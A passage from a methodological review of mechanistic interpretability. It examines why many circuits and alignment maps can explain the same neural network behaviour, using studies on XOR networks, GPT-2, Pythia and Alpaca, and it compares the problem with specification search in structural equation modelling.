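Méloux and colleagues describe another network of the same size in more detail, and it helps to explain such large numbers. In one of its circuits, two neurons are most active when both inputs are 0, less active when one input is 1, and least active when both are. Such a neuron computes "not both" if the cut-off for counting it as active is low, and "neither" if the cut-off is high. Either neuron can be labelled "not both", as long as the other is labelled "neither". An interpretation with three activation levels would cover both readings, so some of the ambiguity comes from treating graded neurons as binary gates.

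Some of the algorithms that fit equally well differ only in labelling. Of 56 formulas for XOR, four had perfect mappings onto this network, with 12 minimal mappings in total. One formula amounts to "not both, and at least one", and another to "neither both nor none". These are the same test with the 0s and 1s of the intermediate variables swapped, and they map onto the same neurons. The other two formulas form a similar pair with a superfluous step. Counting each pair once reduces the 12 mappings to six.

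The remaining ambiguity is harder to dismiss, because either of two neurons can serve as the variable "at least one input is 1", and both choices pass every interchange intervention.

### Larger networks and more tasks

Méloux and colleagues repeated the search on many networks with two to five neurons in each hidden layer. As the layer size increased from two to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 when they started with circuits and from 8 to 3,700 when they started with algorithms. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation, and fewer than 2% had exactly one minimal mapping. The circuit counts are lower bounds because the search covered only circuits that left out more than 30% of the network's components.

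Some of this growth was almost inevitable, because the number of possible sets of connections rises from about a thousand in the smallest of these networks, which has 10 connections, to about a trillion in the largest, which has 40.

Training one network on several logic gates at once had the opposite effect: the number of explanations fell as the number of gates rose from one to four, then stopped changing significantly. Méloux and colleagues had expected a fall, since a network that computes more gates has less spare capacity. A language model is far larger than these networks but also performs far more tasks, so the two trends give no clear prediction for it.

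They also trained a larger network to tell handwritten 0s from handwritten 1s. Its final layers, with three neurons each, contained 3,209 valid circuits, and any working circuit in the earlier layers could continue through any of them. This result extends the problem to realistic data, but the part of the network they searched was as small as the toy networks.

### Rival circuits in language models

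Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, searched for rival circuits in GPT-2. They learned a mask over the edges, then repeated the search with a penalty for reusing edges from the first circuit. On the indirect-object task, this produced circuits of 1,158 and 1,289 edges that shared only 96, compared with about 46 expected for random sets of those sizes. Each circuit ranked the right name above the wrong one on every test sentence, even with all other edges set to zero. Further searches produced 20 good circuits with less and less in common. One circuit had three edges, and the search could still find good circuits with any one of those edges removed.

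This is strong evidence that many different subgraphs can do the task, but weaker evidence that the intact network uses them all. The test only requires a circuit to prefer the right name to the wrong one, which guessing would achieve half the time. When Chen and colleagues delete the first circuit and leave everything else running, accuracy falls to 46%, although the remaining network contains all but 96 edges of the second circuit. The second circuit can therefore do the task alone but not in the damaged network, either because the 96 shared edges matter or because other edges interfere.

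Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, tested every subset of small groups of neurons in three language models with one to two billion parameters. The models answered questions that required two steps, such as going from *The Lion King* to its hero, Simba, and then from Simba to the villain, Scar. For each question, Yavuz chose 12 neurons and replaced their activations with those from a question about the first step alone. In 28 of 32 cases, the model then ranked the intermediate answer, "Simba", above the final answer, "Scar". Replacing the activations of randomly chosen neurons never had this effect.

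The 12 neurons have 4,096 subsets. In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neuron in common could each change the answer. This happened in 13 of the 15 cases where the model had only a small preference for the right answer, but in only 4 of the 13 where the preference was larger. Yavuz chose the cutoff between small and larger preferences after seeing some of the results and treats the pattern as exploratory. The neurons' effects roughly add up, which may explain the pattern, because many small groups can then change the answer when the model is nearly undecided. Those groups may contribute to one shared total rather than act as separate mechanisms.

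### Seventy-five circuits for copying a word

Makou and colleagues tested whether circuits that look different also work differently. In their main task, copying, a prompt contains five words, a target word, ten other words, and then the first five words again. The model should continue with the target. They sorted words into four bands by frequency in the training data, matched the bands for word length, and added a control condition that mixed the bands. They obtained 75 circuits by running ACDC on three fresh samples of prompts for each of the five conditions in each of five Pythia models, which range from 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters.

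In every model, circuits from the same condition overlapped more than circuits from different conditions, though the gap in the Jaccard index was only 0.013 to 0.032. In the four larger models, circuits for rarer words also tended to be bigger. A researcher who looked only at the circuits' edges might conclude that the network has special mechanisms for rare words.

The accuracy results gave little support for that conclusion. Makou and colleagues started with the edges that all five conditions shared, then added edges they describe as specific to one condition. The added edges also raised accuracy on other conditions, by 81% to 97% of the gain on their own condition. In the largest model, accuracy rose by 73 percentage points on other conditions and 76 on the edges' own condition. Adding the same number of random edges raised accuracy by at most 3 points.

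This test is less decisive than it seems. In every model, the added edges restored almost exactly the full circuit's accuracy, but Makou and colleagues report elsewhere that edges found in only one condition contribute almost nothing. The added sets therefore probably included edges shared by several conditions, which would help in all of them.

Repeated searches within one condition are better evidence that different circuits can fit equally well. In the largest model, only 21% to 27% of edges appeared in all three circuits for the same band, yet accuracy hardly changed when Makou and colleagues ran these circuits on one another's test prompts. Edges found in at least three of the five conditions kept at least 99% of circuit performance in every model above 70 million parameters, but edges found in all five kept only 14% in the largest model. If a network has several usable routes and each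 search finds a different one, keeping only the edges that every search found can discard all of the routes.

Transfer between bands was not perfect. In the largest model, circuits found with common words got 72% of the rarer-word prompts right, while circuits found with rarer words got about 83% right on their own bands. Makou and colleagues attribute such gaps to the larger size of the rarer-word circuits. A second task, subject–verb agreement, also showed broad transfer but not the difference in circuit size.

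### Extra connections and a positive control

The strict core also accounts for the 85-point inflation that Makou and colleagues found when an evaluation keeps every outgoing edge of a selected component. In the largest model, the core's accuracy was about 12% with only its own edges and about 97% with the extra ones, so the extra edges made a deliberately incomplete circuit look almost perfect. A full circuit that was already 88% accurate could have gained at most 12 points.

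Makou and colleagues also checked that their tests could detect two mechanisms when a network has them. They trained ten small transformers on prompts whose first token indicated whether to copy a word from the prompt or recall one from a memorized table. Seven learned both rules. In six of these, removing attention heads impaired only copying, and removing MLP blocks impaired only recall.

The search found different circuits for the two rules in all six networks. Circuits for different rules had a mean Jaccard index of 0.21, compared with 0.79 for repeated searches on the same rule. Edges specific to one rule did not help with the other. This makes it less likely that the frequency result came from insensitive tests. But copying and recall relied on different kinds of component, and a difference within the same components would be harder to detect.

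### Whether Mahale's results contradict this

Mahale, who varied the settings of the analysis instead of the words, considered the possibility that the resulting circuits were interchangeable versions of one mechanism and rejected it. The argument relies on Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two circuits are each right on 95% of prompts and their mistakes are independent, they agree (both right or both wrong) on 0.95² + 0.05² = 90.5% of prompts. Their kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, is still zero. Mahale's circuits agreed in this sense on 60% of prompts, with a kappa of 0.015, and kappa stayed below 0.05 at every circuit size.

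A low kappa shows that circuits make different mistakes, which need not mean that they use different mechanisms. Two incomplete versions of one mechanism could fail on different prompts because they lack different edges. Makou and colleagues found kappas of only 0.15 to 0.27 for circuits from different bands, and near zero for circuits from the same band, despite good transfer. (The same-band circuits came from separate samples of prompts, which may have lowered their figure.)

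| | Makou and colleagues | Mahale |
|---|---|---|
| What varied | Word frequency and the sample of prompts | Seven settings of the analysis |
| Networks | Five Pythia models | GPT-2 small |
| Main task | Copying a word | Identifying an indirect object |
| Circuit accuracy | 80% to 97% above 70 million parameters | About 51% to 95%, depending on circuit size |
| Evidence about function | Accuracy on other conditions | Whether circuits make the same mistakes |

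The studies are compatible because they varied different things. Changing word frequency doesn't change the task or the ablation, whereas some of Mahale's settings change what a circuit has to do. A third of Mahale's circuits also had only ten edges, and circuits that small were right on only about half the prompts, so they can hardly be equivalent versions of a working mechanism. A more direct test would be to take accurate circuits of equal size, change one setting at a time and measure transfer.

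Some structural differences seem to reflect different mechanisms. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) compares circuits for variants of the same task, such as indirect-object sentences with three people, and finds that a circuit for one variant often fails on another. The evidence for separate mechanisms is strongest when each of two circuits fails on the other's variant. If only one fails, one mechanism may contain the other.

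### Defining when two interpretations are equivalent

A circuit can have several interpretations, and different circuits can share an interpretation, so comparing one pair of circuits may reveal little about whether their interpretations are equivalent. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) propose comparing whole families of circuits. They define two interpretations as equivalent if every implementation of one also implements the other.

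Nobody can list all the implementations, so their algorithm, Congruity, samples some. It takes two networks with known circuits and alters components outside those circuits to produce variants that should keep the original interpretation. It then checks whether a network's internal representations are closer to those of its own variant or to those of the other network. Closeness depends on how well a linear transformation can turn one set of representations into the other. If the two networks share an interpretation, each outcome should occur about half the time, giving a score near 1. If a network is always closer to its own variant, the score is 0.

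Sun and Toneva first tried this on networks that decide whether ten numbers are a permutation of 1 to 10. They wrote six algorithms, four based on sorting and two on counting, and built 100 networks for each. Networks with the same algorithm scored high. The sorting algorithms averaged 0.43 as a group, but only 0.01 against the counting algorithms. On the task of identifying indirect objects, the average was 0.73 within the GPT-2 family, 0.92 within the Pythia family, and 0.13 between the two. This matches earlier findings that the families use different circuits, although they also differ in architecture and training data, which could affect their representations.

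The definition depends on a chosen level of detail and a set of permitted alignment maps. Sun and Toneva argue that a definition without a fixed level of detail would have absurd consequences. In practice, the algorithm also requires specifying which components lie outside the circuit, so if a network has several good circuits, the choice of circuit could change the score.

### How far the comparison with SEM goes

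Circuits that do equally well on every prompt of the kind tested are like equivalent structural equation models, because more data of the same kind cannot tell them apart. So the advice to look for alternatives before accepting a model also applies to networks.

The comparison does not extend to interventions. Changing M can distinguish X → M → Y from its reverse, but the rival mappings in the XOR networks had already passed every intervention their test required. Rival mappings can all pass because each specifies which neurons to swap, so the test applies different interventions to each.

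Rival circuits also need not contradict each other. When either of two edges is enough to produce the output, "this edge is sufficient" is true of both. They conflict only if a researcher also claims that the network depends on one edge alone. Deleting that edge would refute the claim, because the output would not change. Méloux and colleagues suggest stricter criteria, under which an explanation must account for every part of the network and give causal grounds for anything it leaves out. These criteria could reduce the number of rival circuits, though not necessarily to one.

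In SEM, equivalence is exact, and researchers can use rules to derive many of a graph's equivalents without collecting data. Whether two circuits are equivalent depends on the prompts, the ablation and how much error the researcher will tolerate. There are no comparable rules for deriving equivalent circuits, so researchers have to search for them, as Chen and colleagues did by penalizing shared edges.

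### Whether an explanation has to be unique

Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that an explanation may not need to be unique if it predicts what a network will do and helps people control it. Physicists, for example, use both the Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian formulations of mechanics, which posit different underlying entities but make the same predictions. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) argues for a related pluralism, in which no level of description is uniquely mechanistic and the best level depends on the researcher's goals.

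Méloux and colleagues fixed both the goal and the kind of description before counting the explanations that fit the XOR networks, so accepting different levels of description does not remove the ambiguity. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that recovering a network's true algorithm requires evidence that singles it out. Simplicity can help to choose between candidates, but it left more than one in the XOR experiments.

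*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) makes a more practical objection in response to a proposal by Nanda and colleagues to judge interpretability by proxy tasks that would bring progress towards an ultimate goal. It argues that success on a proxy task supports a stronger conclusion only if that success rules out rival explanations that would do equally well on the proxy but fail at the goal.

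This standard seems right, and it means that whether we need a unique circuit depends on what we want to use it for. Any of the 85 perfect circuits will do for predicting XOR on ordinary inputs. But finding one sufficient circuit is not enough to remove a behaviour from a network, because another circuit may still produce it. When Wang and colleagues knocked out the main heads in GPT-2 small, backup heads kept the behaviour going.

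## Fitting a hypothesized algorithm through a learned alignment

Researchers cannot search a language model exhaustively, as they did the XOR networks, because one layer can have thousands of neurons and may spread a single variable across all of them. Instead, they use gradient descent to look for the alignment. They still choose an algorithm first and then search the network for it, an order that Méloux and colleagues call "what-then-where". *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) introduced the standard method, distributed alignment search (DAS).

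### A variable spread over two neurons

Geiger and colleagues explain the need for DAS with a tiny network that computes AND. Its inputs, x₁ and x₂, are each 0 or 1, and it has two hidden neurons:

h₁ = 0.94x₁ − 0.34x₂
h₂ = 0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂

The network outputs True when h₁ + h₂ exceeds 1.8, which happens only if both inputs are 1. An obvious hypothesis is that h₁ holds the first input and h₂ the second. We can test this by running the network on the base input (0, 1) and replacing h₁ with 0.60, its value on the source input (1, 1). According to the hypothesized algorithm, the output should be True, because both of its variables are now 1. But h₁ + h₂ is only 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, so the network outputs False.

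The algorithm is right, but the alignment is wrong. The hidden neurons hold the two inputs rotated by 20 degrees, and rotating them back gives coordinates y₁ = x₁ and y₂ = x₂. Swapping y₁ instead of h₁ passes every trial. The mistake is hard to detect from the score, because swapping h₁ fails for only one of the 16 combinations of base and source, an IIA of 94%.

### The steps of the search

In a real network nobody knows the right rotation in advance, so DAS learns it:

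1. The researcher writes down an algorithm and picks one of its intermediate variables.
2. The researcher picks a layer, a token position and the number of dimensions, k, that the variable may occupy.
3. The software draws pairs of base and source inputs. For each pair, it runs the algorithm on the base input with the variable set to its source value, and records the answer.
4. It runs the network on both inputs and rotates both activation vectors with a matrix R. It copies k of the rotated coordinates from source to base, rotates the result back and lets the network finish.
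5. It adjusts R by gradient descent so that the network's output moves closer to the algorithm's answer. The network's weights stay fixed.
6. The researcher measures IIA on new pairs.

If h_b and h_s are the base and source activations, the network continues in step 4 from

h′ = h_b + P(h_s − h_b),

where P projects onto the k learned directions. The swap moves the base activation towards the source activation, but only along those directions.

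Geiger and colleagues found alignments with 100% IIA in a small network trained on hierarchical equality and in a language model trained to judge whether one word entails another, as "dog" entails "mammal". Further analysis of the language model showed that the subspace that seemed to hold the entailment relation could be split into two parts, one for each word. Swapping both words also swaps the relation between them, so the algorithm passed every test even though the network had stored the words rather than the relation.

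### Four algorithms for one price question

In *Interpretability at Scale*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023) applied DAS to Alpaca, a seven-billion-parameter language model trained to follow instructions. They told it to answer yes if an item's price fell between two given amounts and no otherwise. Alpaca answered 85% of the questions correctly. Their version of DAS, Boundless DAS, also learns how many of the layer's 4,096 dimensions to assign to each variable, which turned out to be 5% to 10%.

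They wrote down four algorithms, each of which would answer every question correctly. Left Boundary has a variable for whether the price is above the lower limit. Left and Right Boundary adds one for whether the price is below the upper limit. Mid-point Distance calculates the middle of the range and compares the price's distance from it with half the range's width. Bracket Identity stores the range as a single variable. The table compares each algorithm's best IIA with the approximate score of a random rotation. The last column is calculated from these figures and rescales the best IIA so that the random rotation's score is 0% and Alpaca's own accuracy is 100%.

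| Algorithm | Best IIA | Random rotation | Position on the scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left Boundary | 0.90 | 0.50 | 114% |
| Left and Right Boundary | 0.86 | 0.50 | 103% |
| Mid-point Distance | 0.70 | 0.60 | 40% |
| Bracket Identity | 0.72 | 0.60 | 48% |

Wu and colleagues conclude that Alpaca checks the price against each limit. The two best-fitting algorithms are compatible because testing Left Boundary examines only one of the two checks.

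The best support comes from tests in new settings. An alignment learned with the range $5.49 to $8.49 scored 0.94, and 0.95 when the researchers reused it for $2.51 to $5.51. Alignments for Left and Right Boundary scored 0.83 when they added irrelevant text to the prompt, and again when they changed the answers from "yes" and "no" to "True" and "False". By contrast, on a LLaMA network with random weights, DAS reached at most 69% on the first layer, against 66% for always giving the more common answer, and the score fell to 0% in the new settings.

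Two results are harder to interpret. Left Boundary scored above Alpaca's own accuracy, and Left and Right Boundary scored 0.71 on questions that Alpaca had answered wrongly. Wu and colleagues suggest that swaps sometimes put Alpaca in a better state, and that Alpaca uses the same mechanism even when it narrowly misses the right answer. Alternatively, the learned rotation may do a little of the task itself.

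The comparison may also have been uneven. Wu and colleagues searched for all four algorithms at the tokens of the price in question and the tokens after it. But the range comes earlier in the prompt, and Alpaca could store it there and retrieve it when needed. The low scores for Mid-point Distance and Bracket Identity are therefore evidence against those variables at the positions searched, not against the algorithms everywhere in the network.

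### A search around the search

DAS uses gradient descent to search for an alignment, and the researcher can also search over hypotheses and settings. If the first hypothesis scores badly, the researcher can try another algorithm, layer, token position or subspace size and run gradient descent again. The Alpaca study tried four algorithms at seven layers with three random seeds, which makes 84 runs for every token position, and reported the best seed.

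This outer search is a specification search. The algorithm corresponds roughly to the paths between factors in a structural equation model, and the alignment map to the loadings that connect factors with measured variables. DAS refits the alignment map every time the researcher changes the algorithm.

Capitalization on chance is probably a small part of the problem. If each IIA came from 1,000 test swaps, an IIA near 0.86 would have a standard error of about 0.011. The best of 50 equally good alignments would then score about 2.5 percentage points too high, far less than the 14 points separating Left and Right Boundary from Bracket Identity. Wu and colleagues also chose a few meaningful rival algorithms, as MacCallum and colleagues had recommended for SEM.

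A greater concern is that researchers treat low and high scores differently. Wu and colleagues point out that a low score does not prove that an algorithm is absent, because gradient descent may have failed or the network may store the variable in a form that a rotation cannot isolate. This gives researchers a reason to keep searching after every low score. They usually stop after a high score, although an algorithm they haven't thought to test may be better.

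The inner search is also very large by SEM standards. Choosing a subspace with 5% to 10% of 4,096 dimensions means setting roughly 0.8 to 1.5 million independent numbers.

### Why an unrestricted map can fit any algorithm

A rotation is only one kind of alignment map. The definition of causal abstraction allows any map that is reversible, meaning that it gives each activation vector its own code and can turn every code back into activations. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that with such freedom any network can be mapped to any algorithm for the task it performs. Their theorem makes five assumptions:

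- The possible inputs are countable, as texts and digital images are.
- No two inputs produce the same activations at any layer.
- At every layer, some activations would lead to each possible answer.
- The network has enough layers and neurons to hold the algorithm's variables in order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
- The network solves the task.

The researchers consider all five assumptions reasonable in practice, although the third can fail in some language models. They also prove that transformers with random weights almost surely satisfy the second assumption if rounding is ignored.

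The hierarchical equality task shows why the theorem holds. By the second assumption, each of the task's 81 possible inputs produces a distinct activation vector in a given layer. A sufficiently flexible map can encode each vector as two numbers, either of which alone identifies the input.

Swapping the first number of the code gives a new code with the source's first number and the base's second. If base and source differ, no ordinary input has this code, so the map can send it to any activations. The code identifies both inputs, and so determines the algorithm's output after the swap. The map therefore sends the code to activations that make the network produce that output. There are 6,480 such mixed codes and infinitely many suitable activations, so each code can have its own.

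Such a map is a lookup table that determines whether each pair of shapes matches and then makes the network output the result. The network itself could have memorized 81 answers without comparing any shapes.

### Perfect scores on untrained networks

The theorem shows that a suitable map exists, but not that gradient descent can find it or that it will work on new inputs. Sutter and colleagues tested this by replacing the rotation with a reversible neural network, which they could make more flexible by adding layers.

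The hierarchical equality experiment used a trained network with three hidden layers of 16 neurons. With rotations, the scores of two algorithms fell substantially in the third layer, which suggested that the relevant variables were easier to find in earlier layers. With the flexible map, both algorithms scored near the maximum in every layer, so this difference disappeared. The flexible map also reached more than 80% on a network with random weights.

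The next experiment tested indirect object identification in Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. The algorithm had one variable, which recorded whether the person acting in the second sentence was the first or second person named. Only the two larger models learned the task during training, yet the flexible map reached 100% IIA on randomly initialized models of every size. The theorem does not cover these untrained models, because they cannot solve the task. The map can still succeed because every test includes a swap, through which the map can determine the answer.

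Training affected how complex the map had to be. The largest model began to master the task at about training step 3,000. An eight-layer map scored almost perfectly from the start, while maps with one or two layers became perfect only as training advanced. Rotations neared a perfect score only in the fully trained model. This suggests that training makes the variable easier to read and change, though Sutter and colleagues say they cannot turn that intuition into a formal argument for linear maps.

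The test pairs in these experiments contained new sentences but reused names from training. When Sutter and colleagues used different names for training and testing, even complex maps failed on the random model. On the trained model, the flexible map still scored perfectly and the rotation did fairly well. This is strong evidence that the earlier perfect scores on the two models had different causes.

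Flexible maps also have practical limits. One hierarchical-equality algorithm stored the first shape, and its score stayed near 50% with every kind of map. The flexible map could fit it with more than 99% accuracy on 1,000 training examples, but not on 1,280,000. The theorem guarantees that a suitable map exists for this algorithm too, so the one used was probably too small.

### Networks trained to use a known algorithm

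A more direct test starts with a network whose algorithm is known. Sutter and colleagues used a task with three pairs of items. Let P, Q and R indicate whether the first, second and third pairs match. The answer is

(P and Q) or (Q and R),

which is logically the same as

Q and (P or R).

The first formula gives an algorithm with the variables "P and Q" and "Q and R", and the second gives one with the variables "Q" and "P or R". The researchers trained two networks, each to use a different one of these algorithms in its second layer, then tested both algorithms on both networks. The table gives approximate IIA scores for that layer.

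| Algorithm the network learned | Algorithm tested | Rotation | Flexible map |
|---|---|---|---|
| (P and Q) or (Q and R) | The same | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| (P and Q) or (Q and R) | The other | 0.75 | Almost 1.00 |
| Q and (P or R) | The same | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Q and (P or R) | The other | 0.65 | 1.00 |

The rotation identified the right algorithm both times, while the flexible map barely distinguished between the algorithms. However, the training had placed each variable in its own set of neurons, which is ideal for a rotation. A network that learned the same algorithm without this guidance might store its variables in a way that is less suited to a rotation.

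### Which maps should count

Philosophers faced a version of this problem long before neural networks became important. If a physical system implements a computation whenever some mapping connects their states, almost any system implements almost any computation. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) discuss these "triviality arguments" in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* and ask which mappings should be admissible.

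One of their examples shows how a reversible map can change the apparent structure of a system. A small circuit for hierarchical equality has one variable, D₁, for whether the first pair matches, and another, D₂, for the final answer, which is computed directly from all four inputs. It has no variable for the second pair. But D₁ equals D₂ exactly when the second pair matches, so a researcher can define a new variable, B₂, for whether they are equal. The circuit then looks as if it compares each pair separately.

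Suppose the first pair matches and the second does not, so D₁ is 1, D₂ is 0 and the answer is False. Setting B₂ to 1 while leaving D₁ alone means setting D₂ to 1. This changes the answer to True, as the algorithm predicts, but it does so by overwriting the answer itself.

The new description is mathematically correct, but that does not settle whether it is a good explanation. Geiger, Harding and Icard argue that generalization and prediction are the best ways to explore such questions. The test with new names is a good example because it distinguished a trained network from a random one, even though both scored perfectly on familiar names.

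A perfect score also doesn't show where the network represents each variable. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that agreement between two models under corresponding interventions is not enough to locate the variables.

### The dispute over dormant pathways

An alignment limited to rotations cannot build a lookup table, but it can still give misleading results. In 2023, Makelov and colleagues argued in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* that a learned subspace can control a network's output through a pathway that is dormant on ordinary inputs.

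Suppose a network receives a number x and has three hidden neurons with the values (x, 0, x). Its output is twice the second neuron plus the third, which normally equals x. The first neuron carries x but has no effect on the output. The second neuron would affect the output if it were nonzero, but it is always zero, so it is dormant.

Take a base input of 1 and a source input of 5, and swap the activations along a single direction. Two choices of direction give these results:

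| Direction | Activations after the swap | Output |
|---|---|---|
| First and third neurons equally | (5, 0, 5) | 5 |
| First and second neurons equally | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

Both directions would score 100% for any pair of inputs, so the DAS objective doesn't favor either. But the network normally sends x to the output through the third neuron. In the second row, the swap takes the difference between the inputs from the first neuron and uses it to activate the second, while the third neuron keeps its base value. Makelov and colleagues call this an interpretability illusion.

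Wu, Geiger and colleagues replied in 2024. Their argument, as Sutter and colleagues summarize it, is that the illusions may be artefacts of particular evaluations and depend on one's definition of causality. Wu, Geiger and colleagues also argued that an intervention can legitimately change parts of the activations that don't affect later layers. The example supports this last point, because the direction in the first row produces exactly the activations of an input of 5, even though it also changes the first neuron, which has no effect on the output.

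The disagreement is partly about what the researcher wants to know. Both directions can control the output, but the second is wrong as an account of how the network handles real inputs, because those inputs never activate the second neuron. Deleting that neuron would show the difference, since the network's ordinary outputs would stay the same but the swap in the second row would return 1 instead of 5.

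### Linear maps that join unrelated directions

The dispute continued in November 2026, when Sutter, Yao and colleagues described a related problem in *Parasite Features* that can arise without a dormant pathway. A network may have one direction that distinguishes inputs by some feature and another that influences the output. A linear map can combine them, so that changing the feature seems to change the output.

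Their example is the false hypothesis that a subject's gender determines whether the verb is singular or plural. Under this hypothesis, "The man next to the counter" should continue with "is" and "The woman next to the counter" with "are". Suppose a network records gender as −3 for masculine and +3 for feminine, but never uses it to choose the verb. It chooses the verb using number, which it records as −1 for singular and +1 for plural.

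DAS can learn a direction halfway between the two. With "man" as the base and "woman" as the source, the activations differ by 6 in gender and do not differ in number. Swapping along the halfway direction moves both by 3, which takes number from −1 to +2, and the network continues with "are". A rotation can do this only if the gender signal is stronger than the number signal. A linear map that can also stretch and skew the activations does not have this limit, because it can turn a difference in gender into a change in number of any size.

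This small example would fail the test when both sentences mention a woman, because the swap changes nothing and the network still produces "is", contrary to the hypothesis. If all four combinations of man and woman were equally common, the alignment would score only 75%. Swaps that should leave the variable unchanged are therefore useful, even though they look uninformative.

*Parasite Features* reports that DAS found such false features in trained models on two tasks, grammatical agreement and two-digit addition. Those experiments used linear maps slightly more flexible than rotations. Sutter and colleagues conclude that matching an algorithm under intervention is necessary but not sufficient for a feature to be faithful to the network's reasoning, even when the map is linear.

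### Flexibility and the linear restriction

An alignment map's flexibility is much like the fitting propensity of a structural equation model. A perfect score with the eight-layer map is almost no evidence of whether a Pythia model has learned the algorithm, because the same map also scores perfectly on a model with random weights. A high score with a rotation is better evidence because rotations scored much worse before training.

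Restricting the map to rotations helps because it leaves more of the computation to the network. A rotation can determine which directions to swap, but it cannot compare two shapes or look up an answer, so the layers after the swap have to turn the mixed activations into the right output.

The restriction is also a hypothesis that the network stores each variable in its own set of directions, independent of those for other variables. Suppose instead that two neurons, each either −1 or +1, encode a variable by whether their signs agree. The signs agree at (1, 1) and (−1, −1) and differ at (1, −1) and (−1, 1), so no single direction carries the variable. A search limited to one dimension would miss the variable even if the network used it perfectly.

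Real networks have some awkward representations too. Sutter and colleagues cite findings that language models place the days of the week on a circle and numbers on a helix, and that some recurrent networks store sequences non-linearly. The circle is less of a problem, because a two-dimensional subspace can hold all of it. Sequences stored non-linearly are more serious, since the right algorithm could score badly with every rotation.

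Limiting a search to rotations therefore protects against false alignments but can exclude the true one, just as a search limited to error covariances could not reach the true model in Fan's example.

Sutter and colleagues recommend linear maps when there is reason to expect linear representations. Otherwise, they recommend trading off a map's accuracy against its complexity, though they know of no principled way to do this. Researchers who trained simple classifiers to read variables from activations had argued over the same choice for years without settling it.

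Researchers should at least choose the kind of map before they see the scores. Someone who tries a rotation, gets 60% and then switches to a more flexible map is expanding the set of allowed maps until the algorithm fits. The higher score may be due entirely to the new map.

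## Testing the safeguards on networks

Choosing the kind of alignment map in advance guards against one way of searching until something fits. Researchers have tried other safeguards on networks, most of them familiar from SEM or other branches of statistics. The simplest is cross-validation, which here means finding a circuit with one set of prompts and testing it on another.

### New prompts from the same template

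Punzo and colleagues, who studied whether networks predict that a sentence will continue with a person or a thing, searched for each circuit on 500 prompt pairs and evaluated it on roughly 4,000 others. An edge included because of a chance pattern in the 500 pairs would not improve the score on the others, so a good score there shows that the circuit does not merely fit one sample. But all the pairs use the same sentence frame, and the same nouns and verbs can appear in both sets. Punzo and colleagues suggest that using different vocabulary in each set would make the test stronger.

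Testing on new prompts also fails to detect any misspecification that leaves the circuit's output intact. In the earlier example of two edges joined by OR, greedy deletion kept only one of them. That circuit would score perfectly on any number of new prompts, even though it omits the network's second route.

Large numbers of prompts create a different problem for significance tests. Few edges in a trained network have an effect of exactly zero, so nearly every edge becomes significant with enough prompts. An edge whose average effect is a tenth of its standard deviation across prompts reaches the usual 0.05 threshold with about 400 prompts. A Bonferroni correction for all 32,491 edges of GPT-2 small raises this to about 2,300, which is still easy to generate from templates. An edge with a tenth of that effect would also become significant, but with a hundred times as many prompts.

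Significance then depends mostly on how many prompts the researcher generated. It is more informative to report each effect's size with an interval and compare it with the smallest effect the researcher decided beforehand to care about. Saris, Satorra and van der Veld gave the same advice for paths in SEM, where large samples are much rarer.

### New sentences, answers and interventions

A harder test changes something the search held constant. Punzo and colleagues tested their circuits on sentences from a published collection (such as "Amanda was respected by some"), on their own sentences with names as the possible answers, and on the published sentences with names as the possible answers. The table gives the share of correct answers.

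| Model | New sentences: network | New sentences: circuit | New answers: circuit | Both new: network | Both new: circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 85% | 95% | 69% | 86% | 5% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 92% | 70% | 83% | 84% | 47% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 89% | 91% | 89% | 94% | 17% |
| Qwen 3 4B | 84% | 33% | 79% | 94% | 52% |

Most circuits performed fairly well with one change. When both changed, no circuit got more than 52% right, while the full networks stayed above 80%. The original circuits therefore left out something the networks use in the new setting, and no test on the original sentence frame could have revealed it.

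The individual percentages may be misleading. If the right answer in the published sentences is always a person, as in the example about Amanda, a circuit that always favoured people would score 100% and one that always favoured things would score 0%. GPT-2's drop from 95% to 5% looks more like a switch from favouring people to favouring things than the loss of an ability.

Researchers can also hold out a kind of intervention. Most patching experiments change one component at a time, and *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan, 2026) shows that such experiments cannot detect some differences between mechanisms. Suppose that head A feeds head B, that their activations, a and b, are both 0 on the clean prompt, and that b is normally half of a. One hypothesis is that the output is a + b. Another is that the heads interact, so the output is a + b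 + a(b − a/2).

| Intervention | a | b | Output without interaction | Output with interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set A to 2 and let B respond | 2 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Set B to 4 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Set A to 2 and B to 4 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 12 |

Changing one head at a time never separates the two hypotheses, however many values the researcher tries, but changing both heads together separates them immediately. Single patches leave more undetermined as the number of heads grows. If the connections are linear and the hypotheses are polynomials of degree three or less, a polynomial for two heads has 10 coefficients, and single patches determine only 7 combinations of them. For five heads, there are 56 coefficients, and single patches determine 16 combinations.

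Connections in real networks are not exactly linear. In 185 runs on three language models, Kadu and colleagues found that single patches could in principle distinguish every pair of hypotheses they considered, but the evidence was often weak. In 171 runs, the interaction they were looking for had a mean-square signal more than ten times as large when they patched both components together as when they patched one at a time.

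*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a general reason to vary the interventions. If at least one explanation fits a network exactly, new kinds of intervention can rule out some of the explanations that fit exactly but cannot add any. Running more prompts with the same interventions gives a better estimate of how well each explanation fits, but it cannot separate explanations that fit exactly equally well. In a large network, it is hard to know which intervention would separate them.

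### Testing a circuit against chance

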